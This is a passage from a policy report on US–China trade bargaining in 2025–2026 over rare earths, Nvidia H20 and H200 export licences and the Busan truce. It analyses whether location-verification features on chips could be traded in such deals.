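The companies gave the dates for the software letters, Siemens in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) and Synopsys in a press release (Synopsys, 2025). BIS also lifted its ethane restrictions on 2 July. On 4 July, after reports that sales of design software, ethane and aircraft engines could resume, MOFCOM confirmed that the United States was removing its measures (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way*, 2025).

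### Whose leverage worked

One interpretation is that Washington created the new controls to trade them away, and that this worked. The Standard's *As trade war truce with China holds US lifts curbs* quotes a source familiar with the US government's discussions who said as much: "The U.S. have escalated to de-escalate." The sequence is consistent with this, since China's magnet exports more than doubled in June while the software letters were still in force, and BIS withdrew the letters only after China had begun to deliver. Exports to the United States rose more than sevenfold that month, compared with a little over twofold for the rest of the world.

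The July figures make it harder to credit the software controls with China's easing of magnet supply. Magnet exports were about 6% above their March level to the United States and about 5% above it to all other countries, although no other government had cut off China's design software. European governments had also negotiated over magnets, so Beijing may have decided to ease supply generally. It may also have been clearing a backlog, since the earliest applications from April would have reached MOFCOM's 45-working-day limit around the time of the London talks. The Trump–Xi call and the risk that tariffs would return in August also gave China reasons to settle.

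The other interpretation is that China learned it could move US chip policy by withholding minerals. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, wrote that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pressing. The concession in London was small, since Washington gave up only controls it had added in the previous few weeks and kept its long-standing restrictions on advanced chips. But in July Lutnick said the United States had offered to lift controls on the H20 in exchange for magnets. He also said the next round of talks, in Stockholm, would cover where to draw the line on export controls (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick*, 2025). That month, two senior House Democrats protested in a letter that "export controls are not bargaining chips" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

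The two interpretations are compatible, but China came out of the exchange with more bargaining power. The American controls probably helped restart magnet shipments, but Washington gave them up entirely in return for faster approvals that it believed China had already promised in Geneva. China kept a licensing system that it had not had in March, and its short licences gave it regular chances to slow supply again. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University found that the system was still intact in 2026 and that magnet shipments to the United States fell 22% in the year to April 2026, although that period includes the very low months of May and June 2025.

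### What the exchange implies for a chip feature

Both governments could carry out their side of the London deal quickly because each only had to let companies resume sales of existing products. Synopsys expected to restore its customers' access within three business days. Location verification on an Ascend chip would take longer, because Huawei would have to write and test firmware and perhaps change the hardware. If the United States lifted a control on the day of signing, China would benefit months before Washington could check whether it had received anything in return. US negotiators could ask China to act first, as Lutnick did with rare earths, but China would then have to do the engineering before the United States lifted the control.

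Compliance was also fairly easy to check. Monthly customs data showed how many tonnes of magnets had left China, and the software companies announced when BIS withdrew its letters. Even so, the two governments had disagreed about whether the Geneva promise covered the licences. A promise to put "location verification" on Chinese chips would be easier to dispute unless it specified which models it covered, how accurate the check had to be and who would run the servers.

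Design software might also give Washington some influence over Chinese chips. BIS could, in principle, license software updates only to Chinese designers that build an agreed feature into their chips. No official is known to have proposed this in London, and its effect would be limited because installed copies keep working and a cut-off encourages Chinese customers to switch to domestic software. A licence condition might have especially little effect on Huawei's Ascend chips, because BIS already presumes that they were made in breach of US rules.

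MOFCOM threatened legal action against companies that followed the American guidance on Ascend, which was aimed at Chinese chips. It might respond the same way to a Chinese manufacturer that added a location check at Washington's request without Beijing's consent.

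## Nvidia's H20 and H200: sales offered, conditions attached and China's response

The London deal released chip-design software but no AI chips. A month later the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell China the H20, and in December 2025 it extended the offer to the much more powerful H200. Washington wanted a share of the revenue each time, and it attached a list of conditions to H200 sales. Beijing let in far fewer chips than the United States was willing to license. Between the two offers, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking and shut-off functions, which American legislators and researchers had discussed but no US law required.

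### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the US export limits of the time. *Back to the Future*, a note from the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that Nvidia cut the chip's raw computing power but gave it fast memory. That made it poor for training large models but good for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a regulatory filing that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, but the eventual charge was $4.5 billion.

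Nvidia received the letter on the day the United States raised its tariffs on China to 125%, and five days after China began licensing rare earths. According to Rhodium Group, BIS had not turned the letter into a published rule by July. Like the letters to the software companies, it was easy to withdraw.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Pakistan Today's *Nvidia's China chip sales tied to rare earth trade deal* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Other officials now said the April ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. This contradicted both the supercomputer explanation and what the administration had told Congress in June, when Bessent denied any exchange of chips for rare earths and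 Kessler denied imposing controls for leverage.

Officials gave a second reason, unrelated to magnets, arguing that Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself if Nvidia stayed out. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

It is hard to tell whether China gave anything in exchange for the H20. Chinese magnet exports to the United States had already risen more than sevenfold in June, before Nvidia's announcement. Washington may have granted the H20 licences belatedly in return for those magnets, or Lutnick may have linked the two only after Huang's lobbying had secured the decision. Beijing did not acknowledge an exchange. Asked about Nvidia's plans, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation and weaponisation" of technology and trade. A few days later, China's commerce ministry said that Washington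 had approved the sales on its own initiative, and urged it to remove more restrictions. Beijing had a reason to deny an exchange whether or not there was one, since admitting it would have meant admitting that it used rare-earth licences as leverage.

Leaders from both parties on the House committee on China objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, called the decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position on export controls.

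In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

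The revenue share complicated the bargain with China because Washington was now granting the same export permission in return for both magnets from Beijing and money from Nvidia. The revenue also gave the US government a financial reason to keep the sales going, which made a threat to stop them a little less believable.

### The summons over tracking and shut-off functions

On 31 July 2025, seventeen days after Nvidia announced the reversal, China's internet and data security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the company. The CAC said in a statement that it wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 (quoted in TRT World, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control.

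The CAC gave two grounds. First, it said US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location capabilities", which heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) identifies as a reference to a bipartisan bill of May 2025. Second, it said American AI experts had revealed that tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature. The official English report in China Daily (2025) adds that Nvidia had to submit supporting material under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

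Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained such functions. The first was a proposal in Congress, and the second was a claim about what was technically possible, from experts the CAC did not name. American researchers had published similar arguments, such as Petrie's proposal to add usage licences to existing chips through firmware. Petrie was trying to show that such controls were practical, but a Chinese official could read the same argument as a warning about chips already in Chinese data centres.

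Nvidia denied the allegation, telling the Associated Press in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In a blog post a few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer also rejected the American proposals, arguing that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

Such a denial can only describe the chip as sold, and a Chinese buyer also has to consider later firmware. If Congress passed a location requirement, Nvidia might have to add the function in an update, and a customer who refused the update would also miss its bug fixes. Nvidia cannot rule this out with a technical statement, because it depends on American politics.

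In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work. In some of the notices, the authorities asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

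H20 sales never recovered. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. In the quarter that ended in October, it sold about $50 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue, and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. A 15% share of those sales would have brought the US government about $7.5 million.

### How a proposed feature lowered the value of access

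A buyer of foreign chips gains computing power but takes on the risk of losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of H20s is worth 10 to China while it works, and that a sudden shut-off would cost China 30, because services built on the chips would fail. If Chinese officials put the chance of a shut-off at p, the batch is worth

10 − 30p.

Suppose also that a comparable order of Huawei chips is worth 5, with no risk of an American shut-off. The most China would give up for access to the H20 is the difference between the two:

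(10 − 30p) − 5 = 5 − 30p.

| Estimated chance of a shut-off (p) | Value of the H20s | Most China would pay for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 4 | nothing |

At a 20% chance, the H20s are still worth having, but the Huawei chips are worth more, so China would have no reason to buy what Washington was offering. The chip is the same in every row, but a congressional hearing or a research paper could move Chinese officials' estimate from the second row to the third.

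The CAC treated tracking and shut-off as one danger. A location check cannot stop a chip, but it was reasonable for Beijing to be wary of both. A foreign government that knows where chips are can decide which customers to cut off from future supplies, and the keys and protected firmware behind a location check would also make it easier to add a usage licence later.

If the United States puts a feature on the chips it exports, China will give less for them. The feature may still be worthwhile if it prevents a lot of smuggling. In July 2025, though, the mere proposal of a feature made the H20 less attractive, and the feature caught no smugglers because nobody had installed it.

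Another explanation for the summons is that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei and used security as the pretext. Before the summons, Rhodium Group had listed the tools China could use to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, including cybersecurity measures by the CAC and 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had also offended Chinese leaders. The questions in the August notices fit industrial policy at least as well as fear of a backdoor.

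Beijing restricted the H200 even though the US rule for it required no tracking or shut-off function. Dependence on American suppliers was therefore probably the larger concern, and the proposed features gave Beijing a concrete and legally convenient way to raise it. This evidence is only partial, because the location bill was still before Congress.

### The H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff recounts in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). ArcaMax quotes him as writing that, in return, "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". The announcement followed his meeting with Xi in the autumn and, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), months of lobbying by Huang. AsiaOne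 describes the result as a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but even if there was such an agreement, Beijing does not seem to have promised to let the chips in.

BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took force on 15 January. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications. It would now judge each one on its merits if the chip fell below two limits. One is memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Applied to the manufacturers' published speeds for 8-bit operations, this gives:

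- H20: 296 × 8 ≈ 2,400
- H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- AMD's MI325X: 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900

The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by this measure. The limit is just high enough to allow AMD's chip, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it.

To qualify, an exporter has to certify a number of things.

- **American supply.** The sale will not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity from chips for US customers.
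- **Volume.** Exports of the model to China and Macau will total no more than half of what US customers have received for use in the United States, measured by processing performance.
- **Use and users.** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer will screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use them remotely. The exporter also has to list intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.
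- **Models.** If the buyer rents out computing power, it won't pass on the weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) of models trained on the chips to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
- **Security.** The exporter describes how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States confirms each shipment's performance before export. It may test a sample.

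For a single model, the volume limit allows China one chip for every two sold in the United States since the model's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The limit rises only while Americans keep buying the model, so it will level off as they move to newer chips.

The government collects the 25%, which does not appear in the rule, as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The chips have to make that detour because the laboratory must be in the United States and because, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments sent to China directly from abroad. Charging at import probably avoids the constitutional problem with the 15% share, since the tax no longer falls on an export.

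A House bill sponsored by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, would have limited the president's discretion over chip exports. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post complaining that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". A president can offer export licences in a negotiation only while Congress leaves the decision to him, so the bill threatened both this sale and the wider use of chip exports in bargaining with China.

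### Licensed, stored and delivered

China was slow to accept the H200. In January, investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026) reported signals from Beijing that companies could buy the chip only in "special circumstances". Sacks said China was "rejecting" it, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

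Washington kept issuing licences. In November 2026 Mast published confidential licensing records, which are described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had applied to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,000, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the January rule does not exclude companies for being on that list because it defines military end users separately.

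In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then Beijing had begun to ration them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report in the Information that officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

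ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials licensed these imports case by case. Each chip therefore needed permits from both the US and Chinese governments.

The Chinese and US rules were hard to satisfy together. Beijing required companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, while BIS still presumed that it would refuse chips for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Hong Kong satisfied both governments because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that the city cannot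 supply enough electricity to run the chips.

| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) | US licensing records |
| Approved by BIS in that period | 879,000 (Nvidia and AMD) | US licensing records |
| Possible total of Chinese import approvals | under 200,000 H200s | Press report, July 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed sources, November 2026 |
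| Delivered to the mainland | about 10,000 H200s each for several companies | Unnamed sources, August and November 2026 |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter from late July to 25 October 2026. That works out to $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, or about 80,000 chips at a more plausible $30,000. Kessler's mid-July testimony makes large earlier shipments unlikely. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate is too high. Deliveries to the mainland were probably in the tens of thousands.

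On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left these products out of its sales forecast. Losing the sales would cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. The US government's 25% would have come to about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

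### Whether licence conditions can replace features

In its January rule on the H200, BIS asked for paperwork, laboratory tests and promises from the buyer, though it could have required location verification. Several of these conditions serve the same purposes as a feature built into the chip.

| Aim | Condition in the H200 rule | Comparable chip feature |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the approved site | Description of physical security | Location verification |
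| Keep barred parties from using them remotely | Customer screening and a list of remote users | None that identifies people directly |
| Prevent military use | Exporter's confirmation | Attestation of use, in part |
| Limit China's total computing power | Volume cap | None |
| Respond to a breach | Legal penalties, refusal of later licences | Usage licence that the issuer stops renewing |

Conditions are better at controlling quantities and choosing customers. They also need no engineering, so BIS could put them into effect two days after announcing them and can change them just as quickly. They still burden sellers, since Nvidia has to collect much of the evidence from its Chinese customers before it can apply for a license.

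The checks are much weaker once a chip has arrived in China. A laboratory tests it before export, but from then on Washington depends mainly on what the buyer tells Nvidia and Nvidia tells BIS. BIS reserves the right to check certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China without Beijing's consent. The condition on model weights is even harder to check, because a company can copy a file without anyone outside noticing. The House committee said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. If so, officials at least had names to investigate from the forms, but a location check would have shown whether the chips had moved.

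A more capable feature might be worth less to Washington if it stopped the sale. After the CAC's summons, BIS had reason to expect that Beijing would refuse an H200 with a compulsory location check. Nobody in the US government is known to have cited this expected refusal as the reason for omitting the check, and the administration had other objections to on-chip tracking. Sacks preferred physical audits, according to Rhodium Group. The American testing could also worry a regulator that suspects hidden functions, since every shipment passes through the United States before going to China.

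On Chinese chips, licence conditions cannot stand in for features at all, since Huawei needs no US licence to sell at home.

### What Beijing would pay for

Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules still bar, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to Reuters.

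China's government values the same chips differently. It allows some H200s for training, where Chinese chips cannot yet match them, but steers inference to domestic chips. It therefore treats the first tens of thousands of H200s as useful and any beyond that as a threat to Huawei's market. An American offer of 500,000 more would be worth very little to Beijing. The number Beijing finds useful should also shrink as Chinese chips improve.

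Beijing had another reason not to make concessions for the chips, because Washington kept offering them for its own purposes. US officials defended the sales as a way to hold back Huawei, and the government took a share of the proceeds. Rhodium Group also noted that if the United States allows better American chips as Chinese ones improve, China could get it to relax its controls further by helping Chinese chipmakers, without giving anything in return. The argument for linkage by exchange depends on each side giving up something it would rather keep, but Washington was only partly doing so here.

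Access to Nvidia's chips is therefore a poor offer in return for location checks on Ascend chips. Unlike a tariff cut, it would give Beijing more of the hardware it is trying to replace, in exchange for accepting a permanent function on the hardware it wants to rely on.

The CAC objected to functions that Americans would design and perhaps control. A location check designed by Huawei, with keys held in China, would remove much of that objection, but Washington would then have to trust Huawei's engineering. No Chinese official is known to have said whether Beijing would accept even that. The summons shows only that Chinese officials had noticed the American proposals by July 2025, and that they acted against a chip that, as far as anyone has shown, had none of the proposed functions.

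## Busan, October 2025: an ownership rule suspended in return for rare-earth controls

Between the H20 and H200 decisions, the two governments made their broadest bargain of 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the United States agreed to suspend its new affiliates rule for a year. The rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, including those in some goods made outside China, for the same period. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees and soybeans, but neither government's account mentions chip governance features.

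### The affiliates rule

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Until September 2025, these restrictions did not apply to a listed company's legally distinct foreign subsidiaries unless BIS also listed them by name. BIS argued in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could keep buying American goods by creating new subsidiaries, and that adding these to the list one by one took too much work. From 29 September, the restrictions applied automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies together held at least 50%.

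Suppose A and B are listed companies and C is an unlisted company in which they invest.

| Who owns C | Treatment of C under the rule |
|---|---|
| A 49%, unlisted investors 51% | No automatic restriction, but A's stake is a warning sign that the exporter has to look into |
| A 50%, unlisted investors 50% | Same restrictions as A |
| A 49%, B 1%, unlisted investors 50% | The stricter of A's and B's restrictions |

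The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If C falls under it and owns half of a fourth company, D, then D does too, even though A's indirect share of D may be only 25%. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them for a mistake even if they had acted in good faith. An exporter that could not determine a customer's ownership generally had to apply for a licence.

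The data company WireScreen (2025) counted roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the ownership rule added. WireScreen sells this kind of ownership data, so it stood to gain from a high count, but MOFCOM also spoke of "thousands of Chinese companies". BIS expected only about 245 more licence applications a year. Many of the affiliates may buy little from the United States, and many exporters would probably drop an affected customer rather than apply for a licence.

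The rule restricted access to chips and required no features on the chips themselves. It hindered listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but provided no way to trace a chip after the sale. Advanced AI chips already needed a licence for any buyer in China, so the rule mattered more for other goods. The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* mentions factories that make older chips, as well as aircraft and medical equipment.

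### China's controls on foreign-made goods

On 9 October, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China announced several new export controls. The widest, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another. It covered magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts that contain such magnets, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of material used to deposit thin films, for example on chips.

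A foreign-made item on this list needed a Chinese permit if the controlled rare earths in it came from China and made up at least 0.1% of its value. If a South Korean company sold a motor to an American customer for $200, the threshold would be 20 cents. The company would need MOFCOM's permission to ship the motor if its magnet contained 25 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, but not if it contained 15 cents' worth. Neodymium makes up much more of such a magnet than dysprosium, but it was not a controlled metal, so it did not count towards the threshold.

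The share falls when the motor goes into a more expensive product. The same 25 cents is 0.0125% of the value of a $2,000 machine, so the machine could cross borders without a permit. The rule therefore affected makers of components most. However, a second clause, which had no minimum value, applied to listed goods that foreign companies made from Chinese rare earths with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.

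MOFCOM had no inspectors in South Korean factories, so each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration of the item's Chinese rare-earth content, with a warning that re-export might need a permit. A company that ignored the rule presumably risked losing its Chinese supplies. MOFCOM pointed out that the United States enforces its own rules on foreign-made goods in a similar way. It called American complaints a "double standard", because US law can apply to some foreign products however little American content they have. Notice 61 also had an ownership clause like the American one. In principle, MOFCOM would refuse permits to buyers on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which they held 50% or more.

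The notice also affected AI chips directly. MOFCOM would decide case by case whether to permit exports of goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which include all leading AI chips, and of goods for AI research with potential military uses. China could have slowed chip production in Taiwan or South Korea by withholding permits for materials and equipment parts, much as the United States restricts China's chip factories by withholding machines.

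### The tariff threat and the meeting

On 10 October Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new export controls on software, as Ma (2025) reported for Fortune. Both were to start on 1 November. The tariff would have raised the rate from the 30% that remained after the Geneva truce to 130%.

MOFCOM replied that its measures were "not export bans" and that it would approve all compliant applications for civilian use. It presented them as a routine improvement to China's export control system, but also complained that the United States had introduced a "string of new restrictive measures", including the affiliates rule, in the 20 days after the September talks in Madrid. The controls may have been partly routine and partly a response to the US measures. A system this detailed was probably in preparation before 29 September, but Beijing could still have chosen when to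 announce it.

Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and the two presidents confirmed them in Busan. MOFCOM then listed the suspensions of the affiliates rule and the October controls as a single item. The tariff deadline passed without a new tariff, and neither government listed the withdrawal of the tariff threat as an American concession.

As in London, each government gave up controls it had only just imposed. BIS suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks. China suspended its controls after 29 days, before the parts of Notice 61 that covered foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December. The affiliates rule had a different origin from the software letters, though. BIS had consulted four other departments and concluded that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. In its suspension notice, BIS gave no reason for abandoning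 that view and said only that it would continue to evaluate the issue.

### Two accounts of the deal

The governments published separate accounts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) is much longer and more specific about what China promised.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | US suspends it for one year | Same | 9 November 2026 |
| China's October controls | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" | 10 November 2026 |
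| General licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | China will issue them for American users and their suppliers | Not mentioned | None given |
| US tariffs | Fentanyl-related tariff falls by 10 points; a further increase stays suspended | Same, with the suspended increase given as 24 points | 10 November 2026 for the suspended part |
| Port fees on ships | US suspends its measures for one year; China removes its response | Each suspends for one year, China once the US has done so | November 2026 |
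| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | China ends them | Only "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" | None given |
| Soybeans | China buys 12 million tonnes in late 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028 | Only "expanding agricultural product trade" | End of 2028 |
| TikTok | Not mentioned | China will "properly resolve" the issues | None given |

The White House also reported promises that MOFCOM did not, including one to let the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia resume exports from its Chinese factories. MOFCOM mentioned American investment commitments that are not in the White House fact sheet.

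Neither account makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. That hardly matters for the suspended rules, because each government publishes its regulations and companies would notice if officials kept enforcing the suspended ones. Trade statistics show how many soybeans China buys. It is harder to check whether China is deliberately delaying rare-earth licenses or stopping shipments of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

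China carried out its side of the suspensions in two steps. On 7 November, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) (Announcement 70) suspended Notice 61 and five other notices. Two days later, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) (Announcement 72) suspended one clause of a 2024 notice until 27 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025), China had in principle refused all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States under that clause. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some specialised chips. Exporters still needed ordinary licences while the ban was suspended.

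Both governments later extended these suspensions into January 2027. BIS did so in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and MOFCOM did so in announcements such as the one in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

### The licences that stayed

The largest disagreement was about the export licences that China had required for seven rare earths since April. The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, and that general licences meant the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. But MOFCOM can still refuse or suspend a general licence. *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, a note by the law firm Clark Hill, confirms that China did not suspend the April requirement or its ban on exports for military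 use.

The White House also wrote that China would suspend or remove all "retaliatory" non-tariff measures taken since 4 March 2025. The April licences fall within that period, but the two governments had disagreed after Geneva about whether nearly identical wording covered them.

Asked about exports to Europe, MOFCOM (2025) said in December that it had approved "a number of" applications for general licences. Reuters' *China says rare earth controls lawful* reported that by May 2026 Washington appeared to have tacitly accepted the controls. China's yttrium exports to the United States averaged about 30 tonnes a month in the 13 months before the controls and 8 tonnes a month afterwards. Yttrium, which protects turbine blades in jet engines from heat, was in the most acute shortage, so these figures show the worst case rather than the general state of supply. They are still hard to reconcile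 with "de facto removal".

### Blackwell, and the measures Washington held back

Before the meeting, Trump said he would talk to Xi about Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the company's latest at the time. Afterwards he told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell." Hawkins and Xiao (2025) report in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that the presidents discussed Nvidia's access to China only in general terms. The article also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that Blackwell sales were not "on the table right now".

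According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter, officials said Trump dropped the subject because nearly all his top advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and Lutnick, opposed offering the chips. Greer and Lutnick had helped lead the trade talks, so the opposition did not come only from people who disliked bargaining with China. They were willing to trade a rule about who could buy American goods, but not the best AI chips. Trump offered the weaker H200 less than six weeks later.

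The truce also affected American measures that neither government had listed. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions before a planned summit in April. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* carries the report, which lists:

- a ban on China Telecom's US operations, and another on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
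- restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres
- a ban on US sales of routers made by TP-Link
- a ban on US sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses.

None of these measures is an export control on AI chips. The data-centre measure comes closest, since it concerns the equipment around such chips, but its purpose was to keep Chinese hardware out of the United States. The report's sources were anonymous, and the administration may have had other reasons for some of the delays. If the report is right, though, Washington gave up more for the truce than the published terms suggest, because officials also held back new measures that might anger Beijing. They could hold back an American rule requiring location checks on exported chips for the same reason, especially since China's internet regulator objected to the idea in July.

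### Chip features on one-year terms

The Busan terms suit measures that a government can start and stop by publishing a notice. Announcement 70, for example, is a single sentence. A location check on Huawei's Ascend chips would take much longer to put in place. If Huawei needed nine months to build one, a one-year deal would leave only three months for measurements. Huawei would also have little reason to start work before it knew whether the governments would renew the deal.

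China would prefer to implement the function in firmware that Huawei could remove if the American concession lapsed, while the United States would prefer to build it into the hardware, where owners would find it harder to disable. But a hardware function would stay on the chips after a one-year tariff cut ended, so China would be making a lasting concession in return for a temporary one.

The Busan deal's automatic return of a suspended rule, or snapback, could help enforce a chip deal. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) wrote the affiliates rule back into the regulations from 10 November 2026, so BIS would have to act again to keep it suspended. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) therefore advised companies to spend the year checking their customers' ownership. On similar terms, Washington could let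 a restriction return if Ascend chips stopped reporting their locations, without writing a new rule.

This would work only if the United States could tell that the chips had stopped reporting, and the Busan deal provides no way to find out. Unlike a suspended regulation, which needs no inspection, a location check requires someone to run the servers and decide whether a chip that has stopped reporting is broken, switched off or hidden.

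The shared deadline is a further problem. The tariff pause, the affiliates rule, the October controls and the port fees all came up for renewal within a few days of each other in November 2026. A chip feature on the same schedule could lapse because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over soybeans. The governments can set separate dates, as they did for gallium and germanium, but that pause ran only 17 days longer than the others.

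Washington could instead offer to withdraw the affiliates rule permanently. After the suspension, MOFCOM said that the two countries would keep discussing what should happen once the year ended, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), so Beijing evidently wanted more than a pause. A permanent withdrawal would better match a lasting feature on Chinese chips, although a later administration could reissue the rule. The United States would also lose a tool against the diversion of American goods, which location checks on Huawei's chips would not replace.

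## The 2026 summits and the November chip rule

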